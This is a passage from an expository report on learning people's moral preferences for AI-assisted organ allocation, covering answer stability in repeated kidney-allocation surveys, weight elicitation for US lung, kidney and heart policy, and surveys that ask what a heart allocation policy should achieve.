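One interview participant worried about AI because "they don't think like a human. They don't think like me". Keswani et al. and Cousins et al. both take the remark as evidence that people will trust an AI more if it reaches decisions the way they do. Both also cite a study of bail decisions in which Gabriel Lima and two colleagues found that people expect an AI to justify its moral decisions as much as they expect a human to.

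In practice, too, the only way to check the model is to examine how it works, because no one can check a kidney decision against a correct answer. A model that gets the right answers for the wrong reasons may also go wrong on unusual patients. If its designers tested it only on people with two dependents or fewer, they would not have seen how much priority it gives a patient with five.

However, patients who need a kidney are affected by the decision, not by how it was calculated, so if two models agree on nearly every case, a hospital might sensibly prefer the linear one because its weights fit on a single page. The linear model might also be easier to defend. A patient who has waited five years and eleven months would probably rather hear that every month counts than that waiting doesn't count until six years have passed, even if many people think in cutoffs.

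A model also shouldn't copy all of people's shortcuts. Someone may treat one child and two the same because they believe the difference shouldn't matter, or because six features were too many to consider at once. Keswani and colleagues want a model to keep people's considered rules and leave out the noise in how they apply them. But the choices alone don't show which is which, so someone has to ask the person or decide for them.

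The participant's complaint is ambiguous, because they also said that an AI might rank the priorities differently from them. A linear model with the right weights could fix that without imitating anyone's reasoning, but a faithful copy of someone else's reasoning could not. People also reason differently from one another, so a hospital that merges hundreds of faithful models into one policy may end up with a procedure that none of those people would recognise.

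No user study has yet tested whether any of this affects trust. Cousins and colleagues say such studies are still needed to find out how much people understand and trust the two-stage models. A fair test would give people a linear and a two-stage model of their own choices, matched for accuracy, and ask which they would rather have advising a doctor. It would need to include some patients for whom the models give different answers, since otherwise people would be comparing only the explanations.

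## Do people give the same answer when asked again?

A model fitted to someone's choices is of little use if that person would choose differently a few days later. Most surveys behind such models can't detect this, because they ask each question once. In two studies of kidney allocation, participants chose between the same pairs of patients repeatedly over about two weeks. They nearly always gave the same answer for easy pairs, but changed their answers more often for hard ones. How a designer should handle these changes depends on why people made them.

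### Ten sessions in two weeks

Boerstler and colleagues recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, and asked them to complete ten sessions, one each weekday for two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, once in the first study and twice in the second. A program shuffled the features and switched the patients' sides, which made a repeated pair harder to recognise. The researchers designed three of the six repeated pairs to be easy, with almost everything in favour of one patient, and three to be hard.

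Many participants dropped out. The researchers analysed only those who had given at least 300 of the 600 answers, which left 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second. They also excluded any session in which someone gave the kidney to a patient who would lose years of life by receiving it. People who stick with a dull task for two weeks are probably more conscientious than those who leave, so the results may make people in general seem more consistent than they are.

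Response stability is the share of repeated presentations on which a person gives their more frequent answer. Someone who picks patient A eight times out of ten is 80 per cent stable, and the lowest possible score is 50 per cent. These are the averages from the second study:

| Repeated pair | Answers for the more popular patient | Average response stability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three easy pairs | 99.2–99.7% | 99.0–99.6% |
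| A gains 25 years of life, B gains 20 | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| A gains 10 years, B gains 20 | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| A gains 5 years, B gains 10 | 71.9% | 87.9% |

In the first study, the supposedly hard pairs scored between 90 and 95 per cent for consistency. But two of them turned out not to be hard, since more than nine in ten answers favoured the same patient.

Individual participants varied widely around these averages. On any one of the hard pairs in the second study, roughly 30 to 40 per cent of participants never changed their answer, while a few split theirs almost evenly. Only 5 of the 52 never changed their answer on any of the six pairs. Misclicks are unlikely to explain much of this. After each choice in the second study, participants had to confirm who would get the kidney, and they went back less than 2 per cent of the time.

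### What 86 per cent means

Suppose someone has an 86 per cent chance of choosing patient A each time they are asked, regardless of their earlier answers. The chance that they choose A and then B is 0.86 × 0.14, or about 12 per cent, and the chance that they choose B and then A is the same. Two surveys a week apart would therefore get conflicting answers from this person about 24 per cent of the time.

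That calculation assumes that everyone is equally inconsistent, but some people never change their answers and others change them constantly. For a given average level of inconsistency, this variation means fewer conflicting answers. Allowing for the spread that Boerstler and colleagues report, people asked twice would give different answers about 17 to 20 per cent of the time on the three hard pairs.

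Unstable answers also limit how accurately a model can predict a person's choices. A model given only the two patients' details must make the same prediction every time the pair appears. It does best by predicting the person's usual answer, which is right 86 per cent of the time. More data or a larger neural network can't raise that figure, though a model that was also given the time of day or the person's last answer might do better if those things influence the choice. So when a model correctly predicts nine out of ten of someone's choices, some of its errors may have been unavoidable.

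The score also slightly overstates stability, because researchers identify the more frequent answer only after collecting all of them. Someone who flipped a coin each time would score 62 per cent on average after ten askings and 59 per cent after twenty, so a participant with a stability of 60 per cent may have had no leaning at all.

Repeated answers can also show whether an even split comes from people who are torn or from people who disagree with one another. In the pair where A gains ten years and B gains twenty, two answers from different people would conflict about half the time, while two from the same person would conflict about a fifth of the time. Most of the disagreement is therefore between people. Boerstler and colleagues warn that unstable answers make it hard to be certain of a majority as small as 52.9 per cent. With 52 participants, that majority would be uncertain even if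 everyone gave the same answer each time they were asked.

### Close calls

The response times suggest that carelessness doesn't explain the changed answers. On the hard pairs, people took 11 to 14 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer, and 9 to 10 seconds when they kept to it. Leaving out all the quick answers didn't raise stability either. But even 14 seconds is a short time to decide who should get a kidney, so the timings show only that the changed answers were not the hastiest ones.

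The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain much either. One easy pair differed on all five features, as the hard pairs did, yet people's answers to it were 99 per cent stable.

People did change their answers more often when the two patients' scores were close. Boerstler and colleagues calculated these scores from estimates of each person's weights, and on the hard pairs found a rank correlation of 0.54 between the stability of the answers and the gap between the scores. This result is somewhat circular because they estimated the weights partly from the repeated answers, so repeated switching on a pair would pull its estimated scores together. A later study avoided this problem by estimating the weights only from the other pairs, and found the same thing.

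The Bradley-Terry model predicts this pattern even for a person whose values never change. If option A scores 1.8 points higher than option B, a person with fixed weights has an 86 per cent chance of choosing A. Giving different answers on close calls is therefore weak evidence that a person's values have changed. It is still a problem, because close calls reveal the most about a person's weights.

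### Did the way people decide change?

To find out whether people changed how they decided, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session, then compared the choices that models of the same person would make across every possible pair of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on 80 per cent of pairs on average. Models of two different people agreed on 73 per cent, so people's decisions seemed only slightly more similar to their own earlier decisions than to other people's.

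The comparison is unfair to them, however. The models of different people drew on all of each person's sessions, up to 600 answers, while a single-session model had only 60, and models with less data differ more by chance. The researchers partly allowed for this by simulating a decision-maker who applied one rule without error, and even its sessions agreed on only 89 per cent of pairs. They took the gap between that and the 80 per cent for real people as evidence that real people change how they decide. But a person whose weights stayed fixed would also fall short of 89 per cent if they made ordinary slips on close calls, which the simulated decision-maker never did.

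In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) returned to the question with a much larger sample. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 completed at least three valid sessions and 132 completed all five. The sessions were about two days apart. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, who were now described by eight features, including the chance that the immune system would reject the kidney. Six pairs appeared twice in every session. In the two easiest of these, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, while in the two hardest, four features favoured each patient.

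People gave their less usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. This was more common on hard pairs and among people who seemed to use many features. The link with the number of features may be partly an artefact of the model. Fitting a model to 60 random answers will produce small accidental weights on all eight features, so people who answer erratically will seem to use all of them.

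The researchers also measured how much the models from two of a person's sessions agree beyond chance, which they call model stability. They had both models choose between patients in 10,000 random pairs. Two models that each pick the left-hand patient half the time would agree on 50 per cent of pairs by chance. If they actually agree on 80 per cent, that is 30 points above chance out of a possible 50, so model stability is 0.6. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Models from sessions further apart in time tended to agree less, but the correlation was only −0.12, so any general drift over the two weeks was slight.

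Keswani and colleagues then divided participants at the median on both measures:

| Answers to repeated pairs | Models from different sessions | People | What happened over the sessions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady | Steady | 147 | They used few features at the start and relied more and more on the most important one |
| Steady | Unsteady | 49 | They narrowed down in the same way, but started with more features |
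| Unsteady | Steady | 55 | They used many features throughout, with little change |
| Unsteady | Unsteady | 153 | They used the most features, and the importance of each shifted considerably |

Splitting the sample at the median guarantees that about half will count as unsteady, however steady people are. The published formula for the second measure adds up the agreement between consecutive sessions, so people who completed fewer sessions would look less steady unless the researchers corrected for this. The measure of shifting importance is a running total that can only rise, so the informative result is that it rose most among the 153 people in the bottom row.

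These people were also the hardest to predict. Neural networks trained separately on each person's answers made 16 more errors per hundred choices for them than for the group with the most consistent answers. The difference was only 5 per hundred for GPT-2, an early language model that the researchers fine-tuned on half of everybody's answers, but GPT-2 made more errors than the individual networks for every group.

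Some of this is true by definition, since erratic answers are harder to predict. But when the researchers trained the individual networks on the first session alone, the error rate began at about 14 per cent for the steadiest group and 24 per cent for the least steady. Between the 10th and the 200th question after training, it rose by less than four points even for the least steady, so most of the gap was there from the start. This pattern fits erratic answers, or rules too complicated for the network to learn, better than a gradual change of view.

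### Trolleys, illnesses and gambles

People's judgements about kidney allocation seem about as unsteady as their judgements about trolley-type dilemmas, in which sacrificing one person would save several others. Boerstler and colleagues compare their results with those of Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023), who asked 288 people about six such dilemmas and asked them again about a week later. On average, 14 per cent moved from one side of a seven-point scale to the other, ranging from 8 to 20 per cent depending on the dilemma. Another 11 per cent or so moved on to or off the neutral midpoint, an option that the kidney participants didn't have.

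Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also asked participants a third time. Those who had switched sides between the first two rounds had nearly five times the odds of switching again, although most should have kept their new answer if they had switched for a good reason. Participants who said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind accounted for only 19 per cent of the switches between the first two rounds. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did not find out what caused the rest. The switches covered about 3.6 points of the scale on average, so they were not just small movements around the midpoint.

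Health economists, who use choice surveys to value states of health, have collected similar figures. They usually measure how often people give the same answer on two occasions, which is stricter than response stability. A person who is 86 per cent stable would give matching answers only 76 per cent of the time. In *Test-Retest Reliability of Discrete Choice Experiment for Valuations of QLU-C10D Health States*, by Gamper, Holzner and colleagues, people chose between descriptions of life with cancer and did so again four to six weeks later. German participants repeated 80.2 per cent of their choices and French participants 70.6 per cent. *Discrete choice experiment with duration versus time trade-off* reports 76.4 per cent for a Chinese sample after about two weeks, and again people repeated their answers more often when one option was clearly superior.

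Consistency can be much lower. In *Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents*, participants repeated their choices about depression treatment only 57.9 per cent of the time. They could also reject both options, and a third possible answer leaves more room for change. People also change their answers when the choice isn't a moral one. In *Experience and rationality under risk*, people repeated 70.8 per cent of their choices between gambles that they had valued almost equally.

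A group's average answers tend to be more stable than those of its individual members. Moolla, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) approach*, asked 220 Germans directly how much different aspects of health and wellbeing mattered to them, and repeated the survey two weeks later. Only 42 per cent put the same aspect first both times, but the group's average values were much the same. Stable averages are enough for some purposes. *Rationale, conceptual issues, and resultant protocol*, a plan for a study of how people value health gains for children, holds that individual consistency matters less to decision-makers than whether repeating the study would produce the same overall findings.

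Averaging removes only the changes that cancel out, so the average still shifts when enough people change their answers in the same direction. Luyten and Kessels (2023), in *Stability of Stated Preferences*, found such a shift when they asked people in Flanders which vaccination programmes deserved public money, in December 2019 and again in April 2020, during the first Covid lockdown. Among the 612 who answered both times, most weights barely changed, but the weight they gave to preventing deaths fell by about 30 per cent. The researchers had expected it to rise, and they speculate that the daily death toll in the news had made people less sensitive to deaths from infection.

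### Four explanations for the same answers

Take someone who sees the pair in which A would gain ten years of life and has a dependent, while B would gain twenty years and has none. This invented participant chooses A in the first three sessions and B in the last two. There are at least four explanations, and each calls for a different response from the designer:

| Explanation | What the designer should do | Result |
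| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise: the view is steady but the answers vary at random | Average the answers | A, by three to two |
| Fatigue: the participant stopped reading everything | Discard the tired answers | A |
| Learning: the participant is still working out a view | Wait and ask again | None yet, though B looks likely |
| A real change of mind | Follow the latest view | B |

A single switch from one answer to the other is poor evidence that someone changed their mind, because a person who flipped a coin in each of the five sessions would switch exactly once a quarter of the time. More sessions would make it easier to distinguish a lasting change from random variation.

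Fatigue and learning are harder to separate. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, the two groups with steady answers relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues point out that people do this when they are tired and want to save effort, but also when they have worked out what matters to them and no longer need to consider the rest. The early answers are the better guide if participants were tired, and the late ones are better if they were learning. Faster responses would not show which was happening, since both boredom and practice make people quicker.

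Researchers could learn somewhat more from the choices by comparing the start and end of each session. Tired people should recover between sessions, so if a participant uses six features at the start of every session and two by the end, fatigue is the likely cause. But a participant who is bored with the whole study won't recover between sessions, and their choices will look the same as those of someone who has reached a settled view. Keswani and colleagues regard the difficulty of telling such cases apart as a fundamental limitation of learning from choices alone.

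Asking people why their answer changed would often quickly reveal the reason. "I'd stopped reading the bottom half of the list" would point to fatigue. "I hadn't thought about how long ten years is for a child" sounds like learning, or a change of mind. "I honestly can't separate them" suggests that the participant is indifferent, in which case neither answer is a mistake. A few people in the kidney interviews changed their minds while explaining themselves, and researchers could assess their reasons, which a switch from A to B alone would not have revealed.

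People's accounts of their own choices can be wrong. At the end of the 2025 study, participants who had completed all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them. The ratings matched the choices least well among the people whose answers were most consistent, apparently because they used only a few features but claimed to have used more. A researcher who relied on those ratings would give some features too much weight.

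Researchers could rely less on participants' self-knowledge by showing them both of their answers, explaining that the patients were the same, and asking which answer they now stand by. Participants would need to know what they think about the case, but not what caused them to switch. Some would choose whichever answer was easier to defend, and being asked might change their view, so it would be sensible to ask again a week later.

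### Which answer should count?

People are entitled to change their minds, but an answer doesn't deserve priority just because it is the latest. If the Flemish participants cared less about preventing deaths in April 2020 than in 2019 because they had become numb to them, a vaccine policy based on the 2020 survey would still reflect that numbness after the lockdown had ended. But if the pandemic had taught them something about vaccines, going back to the 2019 answers would ignore what they had learned.

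Keswani and colleagues want an AI to follow legitimate changes, such as those that come from reflection, and to ignore those caused by tiredness or distraction. Few people would object to that principle, but applying it gives the designer a good deal of power, because somebody has to label each change and can easily attribute the ones they agree with to reflection and the rest to fatigue. A designer could limit this by fixing the rules before seeing the answers. For example, the rules could discard any session in which the participant failed an attention check, and otherwise use the answer that the participant endorses after seeing both.

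Removing people who change their answers altogether would be a mistake, even though it would make the models look more accurate. A participant who always gives the kidney to whoever would gain more years of life will give the same answer each time, but may have ignored everything else. Among the 404 participants, those who changed their answers least tended to use the fewest features. A panel of only these participants would over-represent people with simple rules, and might exclude people who found the cases hard because they considered more features.

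Someone who picks patient A on Monday and patient B on Thursday may really be indifferent between them, but, as Boerstler and colleagues note, the patients are not indifferent. Each has a great deal at stake. A model that turns a slight lean towards A into a rule will give A the kidney every time. A coin-flip option like the one McElfresh and colleagues offered could help to prevent this.

How often to repeat the questions depends on how the answers will be used. Boerstler and colleagues think one session can be enough when the answers are likely to be clear or when 80 to 90 per cent stability is acceptable, but not for policies on serious matters such as who gets a kidney. Their participants were lay people with nothing at stake, and two weeks is a short time. Nobody has yet run the same test on transplant surgeons, or on patients before and after a year of dialysis, who would have much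 better reasons to change their minds.

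## Should people be asked about patients, about weights or about the results of a policy?

Most people in the studies so far chose between patients. Researchers can also ask directly how much each feature should count, or leave the features aside and ask what a policy ought to achieve. The US transplant network used questions about weights when it redesigned lung allocation, and Zilberstein and colleagues used questions about results in their study of heart transplants. Each kind of question assumes that respondents can do something difficult:

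| Question about | Example | What respondents must be able to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | Should Anna or Ben get this kidney? | Weigh everything about two people at once |
| Weights | How many times more important is urgency than survival after the transplant? | Foresee what "three times" would do to patients |
| Results | Would you accept 55 fewer transplants for poor patients to prevent 692 deaths? | Compare benefits to people they know only as totals |

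Asking people about patients or about weights is decision-level elicitation, because both kinds of question concern how to pick the next patient. Asking about the results of a policy is outcome-level elicitation.

### From comparisons to weights

The usual way to ask for weights is the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which the mathematician Thomas Saaty published in 1977. Participants see two goals at a time and say which matters more and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important).

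Suppose someone says that urgency counts twice as much as survival after the transplant and four times as much as access for disadvantaged groups, and that survival counts twice as much as access. Urgency, survival and access are then in the ratio 4:2:1. Dividing each number by their sum, 7, gives weights of 4/7 (about 57 per cent) for urgency, 2/7 (about 29 per cent) for survival and 1/7 (about 14 per cent) for access. A linear model can use these weights to score patients.

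These answers are consistent, because two times two is four. If the same person had called urgency and access equally important, the answers would contradict one another, but the computer could still calculate weights from them. For each goal, it multiplies the three ratios (including 1 for the comparison with itself) and takes the cube root. This gives 1.26 for urgency, 1 for survival and 0.79 for access, so the weights become 41, 33 and 26 per cent, which look as precise as the weights from the consistent answers. Saaty devised a test for such contradictions, and these answers would fail it, scoring about 0.19 against his usual limit of 0.1.

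A harder problem is that "importance" means little until one knows how far each feature can vary. Someone who calls urgency twice as important as distance may be imagining a difference of fifty miles or the width of a continent. Before the lung exercise, the network hired a research firm to estimate the weights implied by existing policy. The firm estimated the weight on distance at 81 per cent because it had compared a patient at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away. With more realistic distances, the figure was far lower.

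### How lung allocation got its weights

Older US rules sorted patients into classes with hard boundaries, so a patient just outside a circle on the map could rank below anyone inside it. Continuous distribution replaces the classes with a single score, which is the sum of points for several features. The network began using it for lungs in 2023.

The network ran an AHP exercise from 4 August to 1 October 2020 to help set the weights (OPTN, 2020). *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise* (Alcorn, 2020) reports 196 participants, of whom 44 per cent worked in transplant hospitals and 31 per cent were patients, a group that included recipients' relatives. Participants compared six features in fifteen pairs, plus one pair about the costs of distance, and took eight minutes on average, or about half a minute per pair.

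The groups disagreed about some features. Only hospital professionals ranked urgency first. Staff of organ-recovery organisations ranked past organ donors first, while every other group ranked them last or next to last. The existing score gave urgency twice the weight of survival after the transplant. Members of the public nearly reversed this, giving urgency 36 per cent of the weight and survival 64 per cent.

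The network's lung committee did the exercise too, and discussed the public's answers pair by pair. Staff showed members how to convert weights into exchange rates, so they could see how a weight would change the order of patients (OPTN, 2020). The committee then sent four sets of weights to be simulated. The set closest to its own view gave urgency 28 per cent and survival 14 per cent, another gave them 21 per cent each, and the other two raised either ease of delivery or hard-to-match patients to 40 per cent.

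Valapour and colleagues report simulations in which deaths on the waiting list fell by 36 to 47 per cent compared with the old system, with the largest falls when distance had a low weight and urgency a high one. The committee therefore began with questions about weights but had information about results before it settled the weights.

The table gives each feature's percentage of the total score. The first column counts the six participant groups equally. The committee's final weights come from the OPTN (2021), and the policy figures come from the OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*.

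| Feature | Participants, 2020 | Committee, final | Policy before May 2026 | Policy since May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk of death while waiting | 18 | 29 | 25 | 23.6 |
| Survival after the transplant | 19 | 13 | 25 | 23.6 |
| Biologically hard to match | 18 | 17 | 15 | 14.2 |
| Under 18 | 22 | 31 | 20 | 18.9 |
| Has donated an organ | 11 | 4 | 5 | 4.7 |
| Ease of getting the organ there | 10 | 6 | 10 | 15 |

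The policy gave urgency and survival equal weight, much as the participants had, although the committee's own answers had favoured urgency by more than two to one. The simulations and the law also shaped the policy, so this doesn't prove that the exercise caused the change.

Elicitation had little influence on the latest weights. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, found that organs had been going to patients out of order more often since lungs switched to the new system. On 20 November 2025, after a directive from HRSA, the board approved a higher weight for ease of delivery as an emergency measure (OPTN, 2026). The change took effect in May 2026. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, quotes minutes recording that the lung committee voted unanimously against changing the points. Other critics objected that the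 public had no chance to comment before the board's vote and that early modelling had pointed to more deaths among high-risk patients.

The change reduced the most urgent patient's advantage from 2.5 times to about 1.6 times the greatest possible advantage from being close. The network also replaced the scale that converts miles into points, so the weights alone don't show how much a distant patient has lost. One commenter who had first opposed the change later decided that the cuts to features other than distance hardly mattered, because their weights relative to each other stayed the same, but that is true only when two patients live equally far away.

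### Kidneys and hearts at the end of 2026

Between January and March 2022, 431 people took part in an AHP exercise on kidney allocation. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (Larkin, 2022) reports that 65 per cent worked in transplant hospitals, 10 per cent were patients and 1 per cent were members of the general public. The organisers presented each of eight features as a type of patient. Participants might compare someone who could no longer have dialysis with someone who had waited ten to fifteen years.

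These descriptions are easier to picture than "medical urgency", but they make the question partly about patients and partly about weights. Urgency ranked first and nearness last, but a person who puts a patient without access to dialysis ahead of everyone may still want milder differences in urgency to count for little. A few days into the exercise, the organisers had to clarify that the patient being compared with the "very nearby" one lived a long flight away.

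Some comments point to problems that can't be seen in the weights alone. One participant pointed out that a child will probably keep a transplant for a long time, so giving points for both youth and expected survival partly rewards the same thing twice. Another opposed points for urgency because hospitals could easily exploit them. That participant may care a great deal about urgent patients but distrust the people who report their condition.

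The kidney committee noticed that patients and the public gave more weight to past donors, and less to urgency, than other groups did (OPTN, 2022). It used the community's answers to set initial weights, had their effects simulated, and then worked with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to improve the weights (OPTN, 2025). In 2023 the board told the committee to also consider how a new system would affect the number of kidneys that go unused.

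The heart committee ran a similar values exercise from January to March 2024, asking participants to rate how important one feature was relative to another. In a presentation, the OPTN (2024) told them that the committee was "not bound" by the results. *Understanding the Transplant Community's Priorities in Heart Allocation* (Cummiskey, Lindblad and colleagues, 2025) covers the same subject, and Zilberstein and colleagues cite it as an example of decision-level elicitation.

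Neither project has produced a new policy. In July 2025, HRSA's *Modernization in Action* (2025) announced a pause in all new work on continuous distribution so that the network could first address organs being allocated out of order. The heart committee agreed to write to the board about the risk to patients, and its chair expected the pause to last up to about a year, according to the OPTN (2025). In January 2026, HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) still made the restart conditional on finishing that work. In May, the network's kidney page listed the new framework as in process, with a proposal to follow, and in October, Zilberstein and colleagues described continuous distribution as under consideration for hearts.

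Weights affect who gets an organ only when people follow the resulting ranking. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that out-of-order allocation of kidneys rose from 2 per cent in 2020 to 18 per cent in 2023. An organisation that must place a deteriorating organ quickly may skip the list and call a hospital likely to accept it. None of the exercises asked participants how much fairness to give up for a ranking that is easier to carry out.

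### Choosing and matching

A matching task is another way to find out how people trade one thing for another. The researcher leaves out one number and asks people to fill it in so that two options are equally good. For the pair of kidney patients that divided interview participants, the researcher might say that patient A has a dependent and would gain ten years of life, then ask how many years patient B would have to gain to deserve the kidney equally.

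The weight people give to lives relative to money can depend on whether they choose between two policies or name a cost that makes them equally attractive. Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic showed this in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988). They described two road safety programmes. One would cost $55 million a year and leave 500 people dead, and the other would cost $12 million and leave 570 dead. About two thirds of the people who had to choose picked the expensive programme. Other participants saw the same programmes without the $55 million figure, and had to name a cost that would make the two equally attractive. More than nine in ten named less than $55 million, which implies that they would have preferred the $12 million programme if the other had cost $55 million.

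Tversky and his colleagues concluded that the most prominent feature, here the number of lives, counts for more when people choose between options than when they fill in a number. Choosing the option that is better on the most important feature is easy to defend, but filling in a number forces people to consider how much of one feature they would trade for another.

AHP requires a numerical judgement too, so it may also give prominent features less weight than a series of choices would. In kidney allocation, survival might dominate if people choose between patients, while dependents or waiting time might count for more if they state ratios. There is no special reason to treat either method's weights as the true ones. A researcher could use both methods with the same people, show them where their answers conflict, and ask which they want to keep.

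### Asking what a heart policy should achieve

Zilberstein and colleagues object to questions about patients and about weights because both confuse means with ends. Someone who gives urgent patients a large weight may do so to reduce deaths. Whether it does depends on how many of those patients survive surgery, who else is waiting and which organs arrive next month. Few people can work that out, and a simulation can do it much better. On this view, people should say what they want the system to achieve, and a computer should find the policy that comes closest.

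Comments from the lung exercise lend this some support. One participant argued that always treating the sickest first would lead to more difficult and expensive care before surgery and worse outcomes after it. Another rejected the choice between urgency and survival, arguing that priority should depend on how much longer a patient would live with a transplant than without one. Both were reasoning about results, but the exercise recorded their answers as weights on features of patients.

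Zilberstein and colleagues chose six goals with advice from clinicians. In each survey question, participants compared two sets of results and could prefer either one or say they were too close to call. The table shows a sample question and the average weight that participants' answers gave to each goal.

| Goal | Option A | Option B | Mean weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Years of life gained per donated heart | 9.7 | 10.4 | 0.37 |
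| Patients without a transplant who survive a year | 53.5% | 67.4% | 0.28 |
| Patients who get a heart within a year | 77.1% | 75.2% | 0.12 |
| Patients from disadvantaged communities who get a heart | 62.6% | 57.2% | 0.09 |
| Biologically hard-to-match patients who get a heart | 26.0% | 26.8% | 0.10 |
| Average distance a heart travels | 854 miles | 805 miles | 0.04 |

The screen also converted percentages into numbers of people. Option B would mean 692 fewer deaths a year but 55 fewer transplants for patients from disadvantaged communities. The options were hypothetical and did not have to be achievable under any real policy.

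A program chose the questions in two phases:

1. It started with every possible set of weights that adds up to one.
2. It showed two options such that either answer would rule out a large share of the remaining weights. It repeated this up to thirty times, and stopped early if the weights that were left nearly agreed.
3. If they didn't, it made a list of millions of imaginary sets of results and deleted those that could not be the person's favourite under any of the remaining weights.
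4. It drew a small random sample from the list and had the person rank it through further comparisons. The ranking also ruled out many options that the person had never seen.
5. It repeated this until only a few options remained, then found the favourite.

A person's favourite option reveals their weights because of how the program builds the list. With two goals, the options would lie along a quarter circle from (1, 0), which is full marks on the first goal and none on the second, to (0, 1). Someone who cares about the goals in the ratio 4 to 3 will like the point (0.8, 0.6) best, whose two scores are in the same ratio. The first phase is fast but may stall before it is accurate enough. The second is certain to finish, but in simulations it took more than 100 questions by itself when the researchers required high accuracy.

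### Twenty-six respondents

Zilberstein and colleagues sent the survey to members of academic communities, and 26 people completed it. They answered 40 questions on average, with a range of 17 to 74, plus ten more for testing. People who gave up did so after about eight questions, and the researchers left them out. (Who ought to answer such questions is a subject for the next section.)

Opinions varied even among academics. For patients who are biologically hard to match, the standard deviation of the weights was 0.16, larger than the mean of 0.10, so a few respondents must have given these patients far more weight than the rest did. With so few respondents, another sample might have ranked survival on the waiting list above life-years.

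Each person's weights correctly predicted 75.8 per cent of their answers to the test questions, or 80 per cent excluding answers of "too close to call". The share rises to 91.2 per cent if errors of up to 0.1 points are allowed. That is a generous allowance, since the optimised policy described below beat the current one by only 0.13 points. No questions were repeated to check people's consistency, so the study can't show how many of the errors came from the model and how many from inconsistent answers.

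Thirteen participants had also explained some of their choices in writing. The researchers gave these explanations and the earlier answers to three language models, to test whether they could detect something that a weighted sum misses. Without the person's weights, the language models predicted between 64.6 and 73.1 per cent of the test answers. The best language model result, with the weights included, was 79.2 per cent, compared with 82.3 per cent for the weights alone.

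With thirteen people and ten questions each, this amounts to 107 correct answers against 103. The test gives no reason to replace the weights with a language model, but it is much too small to show that explanations contain nothing useful. One of the three models had only seven billion parameters and another was a "mini" version, so stronger models might have done better.

### What the optimised policy changed

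The researchers averaged the 26 sets of weights and trained a neural network to allocate hearts according to the average. The network learned from the allocations that a planner who knew the future would have made between January and March 2019. They tested it on the donors and patients who appeared from April to December of that year.

| Result | Current policy | Most life-years | Optimised policy | Perfect foresight |
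| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Years of life gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| One-year survival without a transplant | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Heart within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Heart, disadvantaged communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Heart, hard to match | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Average miles per heart | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
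| Share of the ideal score | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The optimised policy came much closer to the ideal than the current one. But giving each heart to the patient with the most predicted years to gain (second column), a rule that needs no survey, achieves about nine tenths of the improvement. The survey mainly added fairness. The optimised policy gave more hearts to both disadvantaged groups than the simple rule did, but gained about a tenth of a year of life less per heart.

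Hearts also travelled 20 per cent further than under the current policy. The respondents gave distance almost no weight, but the people who fly the organs might have given it more. In the same year, HRSA was pushing for shorter distances in lung allocation, hoping to make the ranking easier to follow.

The second most important goal, one-year survival without a transplant, made hardly any difference. It differed by 14 percentage points between the options in the sample question, but by at most 0.3 points in the simulation. People had been trading off a goal that these policies could barely affect. The same problem arose with distance in the lung estimate, and asking about results doesn't remove it. The researchers left the options hypothetical so that the weights would remain usable as policies change. A survey meant for one decision could use only the range that real policies can achieve.

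The gains also depend on predicted years of life and on how hospitals behave. A 2018 rule gave higher priority to patients with a certain heart pump. Anagnostides and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the heart survey, report that the share of transplant recipients who had been on that pump then rose from 7.0 to 24.9 per cent. Some of these patients may have needed the pump, but a policy that looks good on data from 2019 could perform worse once doctors have learned how to get their patients higher priority.

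### Choosing between whole policies

A simpler way to ask about results is to let people choose from a list of workable policies. For example, one homelessness policy might house 900 people this year, of whom 80 per cent still have a home a year later. Another might house 800, of whom 90 per cent do. Both would leave 720 people in a home after a year, so the choice would depend on whether it is worth housing another 100 people temporarily.

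In *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, Johnston, Vossler and colleagues (2023) asked 193 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare policies for deciding which Covid-19 patients would get scarce hospital resources. Their program chose questions that would lead to a good recommendation even if the person's real preferences were the least favourable ones consistent with the answers. Its recommendations were 21 per cent better than those based on random questions, as measured by the preferences people reported. Phebe Vayanos, a member of the team, had developed the method with other colleagues for problems such as housing and kidney allocation.

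Vayanos, Georghiou and Yu (2026) return to kidney allocation in *Robust Optimization with Decision-Dependent Information Discovery*. As Zilberstein and colleagues describe the approach, a simulator first produces the results of policies that are feasible now, and people then compare those results. Every option is therefore something the system could do, which avoids most of the trouble with unrealistic ranges. But whoever draws up the list of policies has a lot of influence. If every policy on it neglects hard-to-match patients, people's choices won't show that they object. The answers may also be less useful when the supply of organs changes and the list has to be redrawn.

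### Are results all that people care about?

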